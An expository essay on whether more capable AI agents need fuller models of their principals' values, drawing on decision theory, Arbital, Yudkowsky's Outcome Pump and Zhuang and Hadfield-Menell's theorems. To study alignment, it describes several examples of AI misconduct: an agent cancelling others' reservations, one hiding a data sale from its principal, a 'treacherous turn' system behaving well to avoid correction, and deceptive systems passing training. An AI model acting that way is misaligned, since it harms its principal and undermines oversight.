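# Does a more capable agent need to know more of its principal's values?

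## When a preference affects a decision

An agent is a person, firm or program that acts on behalf of someone else, whom economists call the principal. Lawyers and travel agents do this work, and software now does a good deal of it. A principal's instructions never cover everything the principal cares about, so the agent fills the gaps from its value model, which is what it has learned from instructions or observation about the principal's preferences. How good that model has to be depends partly on what the agent can do. The agent's option set is all the plans it can both find and carry out. An agent is more capable when it has more such plans and when it predicts and compares their results better.

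Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that the value model must grow as capability grows. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from a wiki on the safety of advanced AI, uses the slogan "more options, more problems" to mean that a goal that selects a good plan from a short list can select a terrible one from a longer list. There are two common replies. An agent can practise deference by asking the principal or following the answer the principal would probably give, so it doesn't need all the answers in advance. Or its designers can give it a restricted action space, with fewer options because of rules, permissions or design, so that the plans raising hard questions never come up. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* combines the two in a system that carries out orders of limited scope, can consult its user before and during the work, and needs only as much power as the work requires.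 The article suggests that explaining to such a system how to cure cancer without killing the patients would still be difficult, but perhaps simpler than describing everything people value.

### A test and an example

Comparing these positions requires a test for when a preference matters. A preference is decision-relevant when two versions of it that the agent can't rule out would make different available options best, and guessing wrong would leave the principal worse off by more than some tolerance. The tolerance excludes mistakes too small to care about.

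*Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004), a survey of methods for choosing on incomplete preferences, measures that loss with the "maximum loss of value". This is the most by which another option could beat the chosen one under any of the preferences that remain possible. If this figure is within the tolerance for at least one option, the agent can take that option and leave the preference unsettled. A value model that allows an acceptable choice from a given option set is a sufficient value model for that set, and it can contain very little about the principal's values.

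Suppose the principal wants to get across town. The table lists four ways to do it, in the order that increasingly capable planners might find them.

| Option | Price | Minutes | Location history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | $3 | 50 | stays private |
| Taxi | $20 | 20 | stays private |
| Taxi in exchange for data | free | 20 | sold |
| Lift from a colleague | free | 15 | stays private |

A simple planner finds only the bus and the paid taxi. The taxi costs $17 more and saves 30 minutes, so it is the better choice if a minute is worth more than 17/30 of a dollar, about $0.57, or $34 an hour. Only the value of time matters to this choice, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. If the agent knows only that a minute is worth between $0.50 and $1, it cannot tell which option is better. But choosing the taxi would leave the principal at most $2 worse off (at $0.50 a minute), while choosing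 the bus could leave them $13 worse off (at $1). With a tolerance of $2, the agent should call the taxi without asking, but with a tolerance of $1, the value of time is decision-relevant.

A better planner finds a company that will pay for the taxi in return for the principal's location history. The value the principal places on privacy now matters as well. A principal who values the data at more than $20 should refuse the offer and choose between the bus and the taxi as before. One who values it at less than $3 should accept, whatever a minute is worth. Between $3 and $20, the decision depends on both values. If a minute is worth $0.30, for example, the offer beats the bus only if the data is worth less than $12.

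An even better planner learns that a colleague is driving the same way and will take the principal for free in 15 minutes. The lift is better than every other option, so how much the principal values time or privacy no longer affects the decision.

Capability rose at each step, and the number of relevant preferences went from one to two to none. A new option can raise or lower the number, depending on the principal. If the agent already knows that its principal would sell the location history for a dollar, the data offer takes the number from one to none.

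### Dominance

The colleague's lift wins by dominance. An attribute is a feature of an outcome that the principal cares about, such as price or privacy, and one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. To recognise dominance, the agent needs to know only which direction is better on each attribute, not the rates of exchange between them. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, note that a decision maker can drop dominated options from consideration. Choosing among the rest depends on trade-offs, meaning how much of one objective the person would give up for a fixed gain on another. They also warn that often no option is best on every objective, so the colleague's lift is a lucky case. A wider search will usually eliminate some options and leave several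 others, each of which gives up something the principal cares about.

An agent that knows something about the principal's trade-offs can use a looser form of dominance. Salo and Hämäläinen say one option dominates another if its overall value is at least as high for every set of preferences that remains possible. The taxi costs more than the bus, so it does not dominate the bus in the strict sense, but it does in this looser sense if the principal's time is certainly worth over $0.57 a minute.

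A graph can also show this, with the uncertain quantity on the horizontal axis and a line for the value of each option. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), on assistants that decide for themselves when to offer help, uses such lines to show that a crossing changes the best action only if it lies on the upper envelope, the outline formed by whichever line is highest. The bus and taxi lines still cross at $0.57 once the lift is available, but they cross below the lift's line, so the agent can ignore the crossing.

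However, one option dominates another only relative to a list of attributes, which supports the view that value models must grow. The colleague's lift no longer dominates if the colleague has to drive twenty minutes out of the way or the principal hates owing favours. An agent whose value model leaves out privacy will rate the data offer as strictly better than the paid taxi, because it provides the same journey for $20 less, and so the agent will find nothing to ask about. A finding that no preference is relevant to the decision is therefore only as trustworthy as the attribute list behind it.

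### Why weights depend on the options

People often describe their values by importance: time matters more to me than money, say. Such statements are less stable than they sound. In the standard additive model, an option's overall value is a weighted sum of its scores,

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where each score v runs from 0 for the worst result among the options at hand to 1 for the best, and the weights w add up to 1. The weight on an attribute then measures what it is worth to go from the worst available level to the best. It depends on how far apart the options are.

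If a principal values a minute at $0.60, the 30 minutes saved by taking the paid taxi instead of the bus are worth $18. The taxi costs $17 more, so the weights on time and money are almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Adding a free walk of 110 minutes widens the gaps between the best and worst options to 90 minutes, worth $54, and $20. The weight on time rises to 0.73, although the principal would never choose the walk and still values a minute at $0.60. A value model that recorded "$0.60 a minute" therefore remains correct after the walk is added, while one that recorded "time and money matter about equally" does not.

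People tend to answer questions about importance without considering how much the options differ. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, changed the range of outcomes and found that their subjects adjusted the weights by less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for their weights, using jobs that differed in salary and holidays. When the spread in holidays doubled from 10 days to 20, people who rated importance directly gave holidays no more weight than before, while people who compared specific gains came closer to the right adjustment. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, reports that Keeney calls insensitivity of this kind "the most common critical mistake".

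*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) proposes avoiding the problem by setting the ends of each scale independently of the options being compared. This repairs the arithmetic but doesn't help if the underlying rates of exchange also change, and some evidence suggests they do. Baron asked 53 people, mostly students, about buying a CD player or a television that cost three times as much. To cut a 90-minute trip to 30 minutes, they would pay about $16 per hour saved when buying the CD player and about $29 when buying the television. When they instead said how much longer they would travel for a lower price, the implied rates were as high as $40 and $76. The choice between the bus and the taxi flips at $34 an hour, so the same people's answers about the CD player could favor either one, depending on how the question was asked.

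In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) estimated from an experiment that the average participant would pay around 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added to the set. By contrast, Baron recalls earlier work with Beattie in which the range mostly didn't affect trade-offs. But if a principal's trade-offs do depend on which options are available, then answers collected over a narrow set of options are a weaker guide to a wide one, even when the attributes are the same.

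### Three senses of needing more values

If an agent needs to know more of its principal's values, it may need to know about more attributes, to know about each one more precisely, or to have more information before it acts. A new option can create any one of these needs without the others.

The data offer created a need for another attribute, and principals are poor at supplying attributes unprompted. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found in *Generating Objectives* that people making decisions left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. Siebert and Keeney (2015) found in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* that decision makers also identified less than half of their alternatives in important personal decisions. A planner that fills in the missing options may therefore find plans whose drawbacks involve attributes that nobody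 listed.

A new option can require an agent to know its principal's weights more precisely, even if it adds no new attribute. Salo and Hämäläinen give a case with two attributes, here called speed and comfort, in which one option scores 0.7 on speed and 0 on comfort and its rival scores 0 and 0.6. The best choice switches where the weight on speed is about 0.46. Adding a compromise that scores 0.6 and 0.225 creates two switching points, at about 0.38 and 0.69, with the compromise best in between. An agent that knew only that the weight lay between 0.5 and 0.8 could choose the first option without knowing more before the compromise was added, but could not identify the best option afterwards.

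Fine precision is often worth little, though, because options near a switching point are nearly equally good. In that case an agent that settles on the compromise loses at most 0.035. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) gives another example, in which a host must choose between an outdoor and an indoor party without knowing the weather. The outdoor party has an expected value of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The indoor party's is estimated at 0.61, but a careful assessment of the host's preferences could put it anywhere from 0.56 to 0.66. The assessment would have about a one in three chance of reversing the decision, yet its expected benefit is only about 0.004. The loss from missing an attribute entirely has no such limit. If the principal would have wanted $500 for the location history, the agent that overlooked privacy has cost them $480 compared with paying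 for the taxi.

There is also a limit to how precisely preferences can be measured. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people about choosing an apartment. The weights derived from their answers depended on which attribute served as the reference point. Using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced this bias.

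Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected value of choosing after an answer arrives, minus the expected value of choosing now. Suppose the agent thinks a minute is equally likely to be worth $0.40 or $0.80, and only the bus and the paid taxi are available. Without asking, it should take the taxi, at an expected cost of $32 in money and time. If it asks first, it will take the bus in one case (a cost of $23) and the taxi in the other ($36), for an average of $29.50. Asking is therefore worth $2.50. The agent should not ask if interrupting the principal costs more than that, and once the lift is available, asking is worth nothing.

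Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into agents based on large language models. The agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its final choice, weighs that against the user's effort in answering, and acts once no question is worth the effort. On tasks that included recommending one of three flights, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers also stress that greater capability alone cannot resolve a vague request, because the missing facts are in the user's head. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking with acting first and letting the user correct the result. Acting first can work well for a draft itinerary, but not for a sale of personal data, which the user cannot undo.

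If we treat the principal's preferences as the unknown, there is a fairly exact answer to whether more options make information more valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that an extra option never lowers the value of information, for any starting belief and any kind of information, only if the option is "refining", meaning that wherever it is the best choice, the same existing option would otherwise have been best. In his example, a doctor whose patient's hand may be sprained or broken can apply a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, makes a diagnosis more valuable. Adding gentle exercises, which replace each existing treatment in some cases, can make it less valuable, because a doctor who is unsure can prescribe them and a little extra evidence will not change that. The data offer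 is like the exercises. It replaces the bus for some principals and the paid taxi for others, so for some beliefs it makes asking less useful.

The effect of removing options is more predictable. Whitmeyer shows that it can never make information more valuable across the board, unless all the removed options or all the remaining ones were already dominated. This gives some support to restricting what agents may do, but the exception can occur in practice. A rule against troubling colleagues would remove the lift, leave three options that the lift had dominated, and bring back the questions about time and privacy.

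*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows that every kind of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel decision, with the two payoffs added. An agent that gets better at finding routes across town may need to know more of its principal's values or fewer, but if it also takes on the hotel booking as a separate choice, knowing those values is at least as useful as before.

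## Thought experiments about wider search

In old stories about wishes, the power to grant them causes the trouble. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his bread, wine and daughter turned to gold too. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, apply such stories to AI agents that can use browsers, inboxes and bank accounts. A friend getting you coffee won't bring raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, although you never ruled these out. An agent without the same background knowledge might respond to a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's database to force a booking. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, report a real case in which an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. A less capable agent would have had to say that the class was full.

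### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), replaces the genie with an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and understands no English. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so its owner experiences only futures without a reset. The owner can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads brings a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the owner will see a fair coin land tails 99 times in 100.

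In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and cannot reach their elderly mother in a burning building. The owner uses a photograph to pick her out and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which the wish allowed because it specified her position but not her survival.

The pump also has a Regret Button. With every wish, any future in which the owner presses the button is almost certain to be reset, which should exclude results the owner would hate. But a burning beam falls on the owner before they can reach the button. The safeguard depends on the owner pressing the button, but it does not require that the owner survive to do so.

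Suppose the owner tries again and forbids explosions. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The extra clause ruled out one way of killing her but didn't require that she live. Requiring that would not be enough either, because she could survive with terrible burns, terrified after a monster carries her out, or alone on a desert island. The owner also cares about her health, her peace of mind and her contact with her family.

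A full specification would need both a long list of attributes and the rates of exchange between them. Yudkowsky thinks it is clearly acceptable for the family dog to die while fetching help, though better if it doesn't. It is less clear whether it would be acceptable to lose a convicted murderer or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, or whether the answer changes if the mother has only eighteen months to live.

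Yudkowsky argues that the first wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find appalling. For example, some early biologists expected that natural selection favouring small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

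The essay concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A more powerful genie could increase the mother's distance from the building with a nuclear weapon, or by flinging her out of the solar system, and a more intelligent one could do something no human would think of. Nobody can foresee all these routes, so nobody can say in advance which values are needed to judge the one the genie takes. Yudkowsky exempts genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, so his conclusion depends on the genie's capability.

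One objection is that the pump, as the essay describes it, would usually produce an ordinary rescue. It multiplies the normal probability of each future by that future's chance of escaping a reset. Suppose that without the pump, a rescue would happen 1 time in 100, and an explosion that throws the mother clear 1 time in 1,000,000. If both satisfy the wish equally well, the rescue remains 10,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely only if the owner favours it by a factor of more than 10,000, for example by rewarding extra distance very steeply.

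Defenders of the story answer that physics sets the odds, not what people consider normal. If no firefighter is close enough, a spark near a gas main could be more probable than a timely rescue. That may be true of this building, but the objection still shifts much of the blame from the shortness of the wish to how hard the machine selects. Quantilizers apply the same idea by sampling from ordinary plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The idea helps less with requests that ordinary events almost never satisfy, which are the ones people have most reason to give their most capable agents.

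### Knowing values and acting on them

Language models can now answer questions about whether someone would want their mother out of the building alive, and some readers took this as a refutation of the essay. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people) could predict human preferences. The Outcome Pump is not an AI and makes no predictions, so its failures come entirely from what its owner told it to bring about.

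In a longer comment, Yudkowsky separates a system's beliefs from its preference function, the part that ranks outcomes and steers its choices. Predicting what people would say about the burning building takes only beliefs. Granting the wish safely requires the same information in the preference function. He guesses the amount is more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, and uses 13,333 as a stand-in. The essay leaves open the possibility that supplying those bits is as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

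In the example of the taxi company that buys location histories, an agent could predict perfectly that its principal would be furious about the sale and still accept the offer, because its goal covers only money and time. It might even use the prediction to keep the sale quiet. A detailed model of the principal's values therefore offers protection only if it governs what the agent does. A more capable agent will probably predict people better, since such predictions are useful for almost any goal, but this gives no reason to expect its goal to improve as well.

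Critics who answered Yudkowsky's comment said that language models trained to follow instructions already carry them out largely as intended, rather than merely understanding them, though with lapses such as writing a rhyming poem when the user wanted one without rhymes. One critic asked him to say at what level of capability serious misreadings should begin, so that his claim could be tested. Another argued that systems had gained understanding before dangerous capability, so developers can train them to act on that understanding, although a deceptive system could pass the same training. These replies are good evidence that developers can make systems act on human preferences to a useful degree, but they don't establish how much of those preferences a far more capable system would need.

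### "More options, more problems"

Arbital describes a system whose goal is always to produce as many smiles as possible, but whose best way of doing so changes as it becomes more capable. While the system is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its assigned work well, so it behaves as its programmers want. Then it gains control of some simple robots and discovers that it can make people smile by tickling them. The programmers stop this, but the system later learns enough about people to consider giving them heroin. With still more power, it could stretch faces into smiles with steel fingers, or turn whole galaxies into microscopic smiling faces.

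Arbital also states the problem semi-formally. Let V measure what people truly value, with zero standing for the result of never running the system, and let U be the system's own goal. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies that it can find early on, and Π₂ is the wider set that it can find later. Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U. The problem occurs when

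E[V | π₁] > 0 but E[V | π₂] < 0.

At the early stage, the programmers and the system both expect a good result. Later, the system expects an outcome that people would hate and chooses it because it is maximising U, not because it is mistaken about what will happen. Arbital distinguishes this from a "treacherous turn", in which the system already expects the bad outcome at the early stage and behaves well to avoid correction.

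The trip across town shows how what the formula describes can happen. Suppose the principal values a minute at $0.60 and their location history at $500, while the agent's goal leaves out privacy. We compare each result with the bus trip the principal would have made without help. When the agent finds the paid taxi, the principal is $1 better off. When it finds the data offer, it switches to that, leaving the principal $479 worse off. When it finds the colleague's lift, it switches again, and the principal is $24 better off. The goal was equally incomplete each time, so a wider search can also prevent the harm a bad goal would otherwise cause.

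Arbital gives three reasons to expect the harmful case. One is that a goal learned from examples may fit only the options in those examples. If every smile in the training data belonged to a pleased person, the data cannot show whether the aim is smiles or pleased people. The difference matters only when the system finds a way to produce one without the other.

Another reason is that programmers may correct a bad behaviour without removing its cause. In the smile story, they stop the tickling, but the system still pursues smiles and finds that heroin produces them. Arbital calls this kind of failure the nearest unblocked strategy, and the window in the Outcome Pump story is another example.

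The remaining reason is that the option with the highest score is likely to be one that the agent has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about nine times in ten. If the list had only one bad action, the agent would pick it less than four times in ten. An agent that finds more options of a kind it understands poorly is therefore more likely to make a bad choice.

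The harm in Arbital's example comes from adding options that are both worse and harder to judge, not from the longer list itself. If every option is really worth $10 and every estimate has the smaller error, going from 10 options to 1,000 raises the winner's expected overestimate from about $3 to about $6.50, but the agent still gets $10.

According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly worked out when this selection does harm. It does no harm in Arbital's example, where two quantities follow a joint normal distribution and tend to rise together, but only one is visible. Picking the highest visible value is then the best way to get a high value of the hidden one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are rare enough, a system that optimises a flawed reward harder can still achieve arbitrarily high true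 utility, but if they are more common, a standard penalty for straying from the system's original behaviour doesn't solve the problem.

### Edge instantiation

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme of what is possible, where it looks nothing like what they had in mind. Strange results would then be a systematic tendency, not just an unlucky reading of an ambiguous goal. The smile-maximiser makes its faces microscopic because a given amount of matter yields the most faces when each is as small as possible. The article traces the example to Bill Hibbard's early suggestion that AI systems could learn from pictures of smiling people to make humans happy.

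In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made the general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". A travel agent whose only goal is speed will spend another $1,000 to save one second, because its objective doesn't include money. In Arbital's example, maximising human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

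Russell wrote "often", but how often is in doubt. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the remark for objectives that push a variable to unusual values, but finds it less obvious when the variables need only reach plausible ones. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system would go to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly. That seems too strong, since the fast travel agent only needs to be fairly sure that the expensive route is quicker. Uncertainty could well deter an agent from an extreme plan that might backfire on its own goal, but it does not protect things like the principal's savings, whose loss would not affect that goal.

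A natural response is to ask the agent for less. Arbital tests this on a version of the sorcerer's apprentice in which an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the building.

An agent rewarded without limit for adding water can be expected to flood the building. If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the agent could comply by building other agents to cause the flood. If the designer instead gives full reward for four buckets and no extra reward for more, the agent might calculate that repeated filling raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%, and so still flood the building.

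Finally, the designer could tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. The flood also passes that test, so the outcome depends on how the agent generates plans. If part of its search favors plans that take up less disk space, for example, and the flood has the shorter description, the agent may propose the flood first. This last step is weaker than the others because it shows that an undemanding goal permits the flood, but not that the search would be likely to produce it.

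Arbital names two assumptions behind the argument. The first, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence doesn't by itself lead an agent to pursue what people meant. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring plan would be exactly what people wanted, however extreme it looked.

The article describes three ways out:

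- **Full coverage.** The agent's goal includes everything that people care about, so no variable that matters to them is left unconstrained.
- **Limited optimisation.** The agent reliably comes up with solutions that people would consider normal, and no stage of its search pushes towards an extreme.
- **Low impact.** The agent avoids large effects on anything that people would regard as important, including many things that they don't particularly value.

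Only full coverage requires a complete account of the principal's values. A low-impact agent needs a broad idea of what counts as a large change, but it doesn't need to know whether the principal would welcome the change or how much it would be worth. A limited optimiser needs some sense of what is normal, which it might get from examples of ordinary behaviour.

Arbital treats both alternatives as unsolved. No formal measure of impact with the right meaning was known when the article was written, and the article warns that some perverse solutions have only small effects. It is also unclear how to make "don't try so hard" apply to every part of an agent and to any other agents it builds. Still, the argument leaves three possible solutions, so it cannot establish that the first is necessary.

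### From a harmful goal to a growing value model

These thought experiments mostly concern an agent that maximises a fixed goal. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that it is controversial whether AI systems can be modelled this way. Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that designers should stop building systems around a fixed, known objective and make them uncertain about the true objective. Such a system has a reason to pay attention to people, because their reactions are evidence about what it should do.

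Arbital replies that designers would still have to define what the system is uncertain about, and could get that wrong. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains want most, in some technical sense. While the system knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail, concludes that by this definition people want heroin, and learns nothing new from the shouting. Uncertainty therefore helps only while it covers the designers' own mistakes, and a more capable system may resolve it without correcting them. This is a serious reply to one design, but the failure comes from a bad definition, and a system with very detailed knowledge of people could fail the same way.

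Even if an agent does maximise a fixed goal, more argument is needed to show that a sufficient value model must grow. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first, which is trivially true, is that maximising a stand-in for your goal achieves no more of the goal than maximising the goal itself. The second is that pursuing the stand-in harder will eventually make things worse, which is not trivial and is false for some pairs of goals. "More options, more problems" depends on the second claim. Even if that claim holds, it follows only that a given wrong goal can do more harm when there are more options, which doesn't settle how much information a good enough goal would contain.

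That amount grows only if new options keep involving values that the agent's goal leaves out. The number of bad plans can rise much faster than the number of missing values. A goal that included the mother's survival would count against both the explosion and the fall from the window, along with every other plan that kills her. Counting against the desert island requires another value, since she is alive and unhurt there. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that many such values would need to be added, but he chose them to make that point, and they don't show how often an agent with real tasks would come across one.

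There must also be no simpler way to deal with the new options. A rule against selling personal data would exclude the taxi company's offer without recording how much the principal values privacy, and the agent could ask the principal about this one trip. The Outcome Pump allows little of this, because its owner enters a wish once and the machine selects among all possible futures at once, without being able to ask a question. Under those conditions, not knowing which values will matter is a good reason to put them all in beforehand. An agent that can show its plan to the principal before acting may need only the values that bear on that plan. Schneier and Raghavan similarly say that people usually know enough to interpret a request or else know to ask. Arbital's writers on task-directed AI disagree with those who want full coverage about whether this would still work for a very capable system.

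Finally, the need to know more of the principal's values cannot grow forever. Yudkowsky says that a finite description, even if a long one, would cover every judgement a person would make, and his figure of 13,333 bits stands for an amount that doesn't depend on the genie's power. On his view, a more capable agent can need to know more of a person's values, up to all of them, but the total is fixed. His essay describes weak genies, which don't need to know these values, and powerful ones, which need to know them all. He doesn't say whether the need rises gradually between the two or jumps once an agent can find the first disastrous plan.

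## Proofs about objectives that leave values out

Unlike a thought experiment, which shows that something can go wrong in one story, a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, so the question becomes which agents and tasks meet them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved several theorems about a principal who cannot describe everything they care about.

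In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The principal's true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The principal gives the agent a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything the principal wants. The proxy depends on J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the agent changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

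Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

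### Omitted attributes fall to the floor

By Theorem 1, if the process settles at a state s*, then s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits. If an omitted attribute is still above its floor, the agent can lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the process had not yet settled. Russell wrote that unconstrained variables "often" go to extreme values. In this model they always do, because all attributes draw on the same resources.

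Suppose that, for the recommendation system, each floor is 0, revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 5. The table shows an agent that uses up spare resources before it takes any from the omitted attributes.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
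| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises to its maximum of 20 and then falls. The last step is especially wasteful, since the agent gives up 2 units of diversity and well-being for 0.14 units of revenue and engagement. The designers still end up better off than they began, at 14.1 instead of 12, even though the proxy left out half of what they cared about. If all four attributes had started at 4.5, for a utility of 18, the same proxy would have made them worse off. We can therefore use Theorem 1 to predict where the omitted attributes end up, but not whether the principal ends up worse off.

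Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Then for every u, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its J attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is some number B such that if bₖ is below B, full optimisation takes true utility to u or lower. The converse also holds. If the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy with fewer than L attributes that the agent can push to its limit without utility staying below that u.

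The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1, starting with a utility level u that the principal would hate to reach. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the agent can reduce that attribute a little further from there and raise the proxy. The states with the highest proxy value must therefore have utility below u.

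One sufficient condition for compactness is a form of diminishing returns. The attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. For example, the millionth advertisement adds little to what a company wants but still takes attention away from something else.

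The condition about the floor matters as much as compactness. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If the world starts at (2, 2) and beauty cannot fall below 0, the agent ends at about (4.25, 0). With this floor, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would gain another 0.07 of happiness, and utility would fall to about −5.7.

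An agent with more power over the world can push an omitted attribute lower, so an omission that was harmless for a weak agent can become disastrous for a strong one. Theorem 2 therefore supports the claim that a more capable agent needs to know about more attributes, up to all L of them. It doesn't measure how much information the agent needs about each one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the total information needed, but under different assumptions.

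Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Theorem 2 does not apply to such functions, although maximising the proxy may still do harm. He instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Whether an omission does harm therefore depends partly on how well off the principal already was. In the recommendation example, the best possible utility with diversity at 0 is 17.3, so the condition holds for the start at 18 but not for the start at 12.

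One attribute can also be enough however far the agent optimises. In another of Neth's examples, a unit of y uses the same resources as a unit of x but is always worth twice as much. Maximising y alone then maximises true utility, wherever the floors lie. The example violates compactness because returns never diminish.

### Leaving the other attributes alone

Suppose instead that the recommendation system is not allowed to change diversity or well-being. With both held at 5, half the budget of 100 remains for revenue and engagement, which each rise to 5. True utility ends at 20 rather than 14.1, though the system optimizes the same proxy.

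Proposition 2 generalises this. Write s_J for the attributes that the proxy mentions and s_K for the others, which stay at their starting values s_K⁰. If the proxy is

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰),

it equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so each gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the principal. This favours the reply that limits on action can keep a value model small. The agent in the example doesn't need to know how much well-being is worth, or whether more of it would be good.

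In general, though, someone must know enough about the omitted attributes to build the right proxy. When utility is a simple sum, the levels of the omitted attributes don't affect how the agent should trade revenue against engagement. But if engagement did more good in a healthy community than in an unhealthy one, the designers would need to know the current level of well-being, though not how to compare it with other levels.

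The restriction can also prevent improvements. The result of 20 depended on diversity and well-being starting at 5, their ideal level. If the system started at (1, 1, 7, 7), those two attributes would use up 98 of the 100 units, and utility would stay at 16 because the agent could not trade a little diversity for a lot of revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and Proposition 2 assumes that this problem is solved. A designer who could list every attribute in order to protect it would already have done much of the work that the proxy was meant to avoid, so the result helps most when the agent has no access to whole areas of the principal's life. For example, an agent that cannot open the principal's bank account can leave it unchanged without any concept of savings.

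### Changing the proxy along the way

The other way to keep the proxy short is to update it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained for each extra unit of resources spent on it. In the recommendation example this is 1/(2sᵢ), so revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 when it stands at 1 and about 0.07 when it stands at 7.

From (1, 1, 7, 7), reducing diversity by 0.1 frees enough resources to raise revenue by about 0.55. From (7, 7, 1, 1), the same reduction raises revenue by only 0.014. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement is a good guide in the first case and a bad one in the second.

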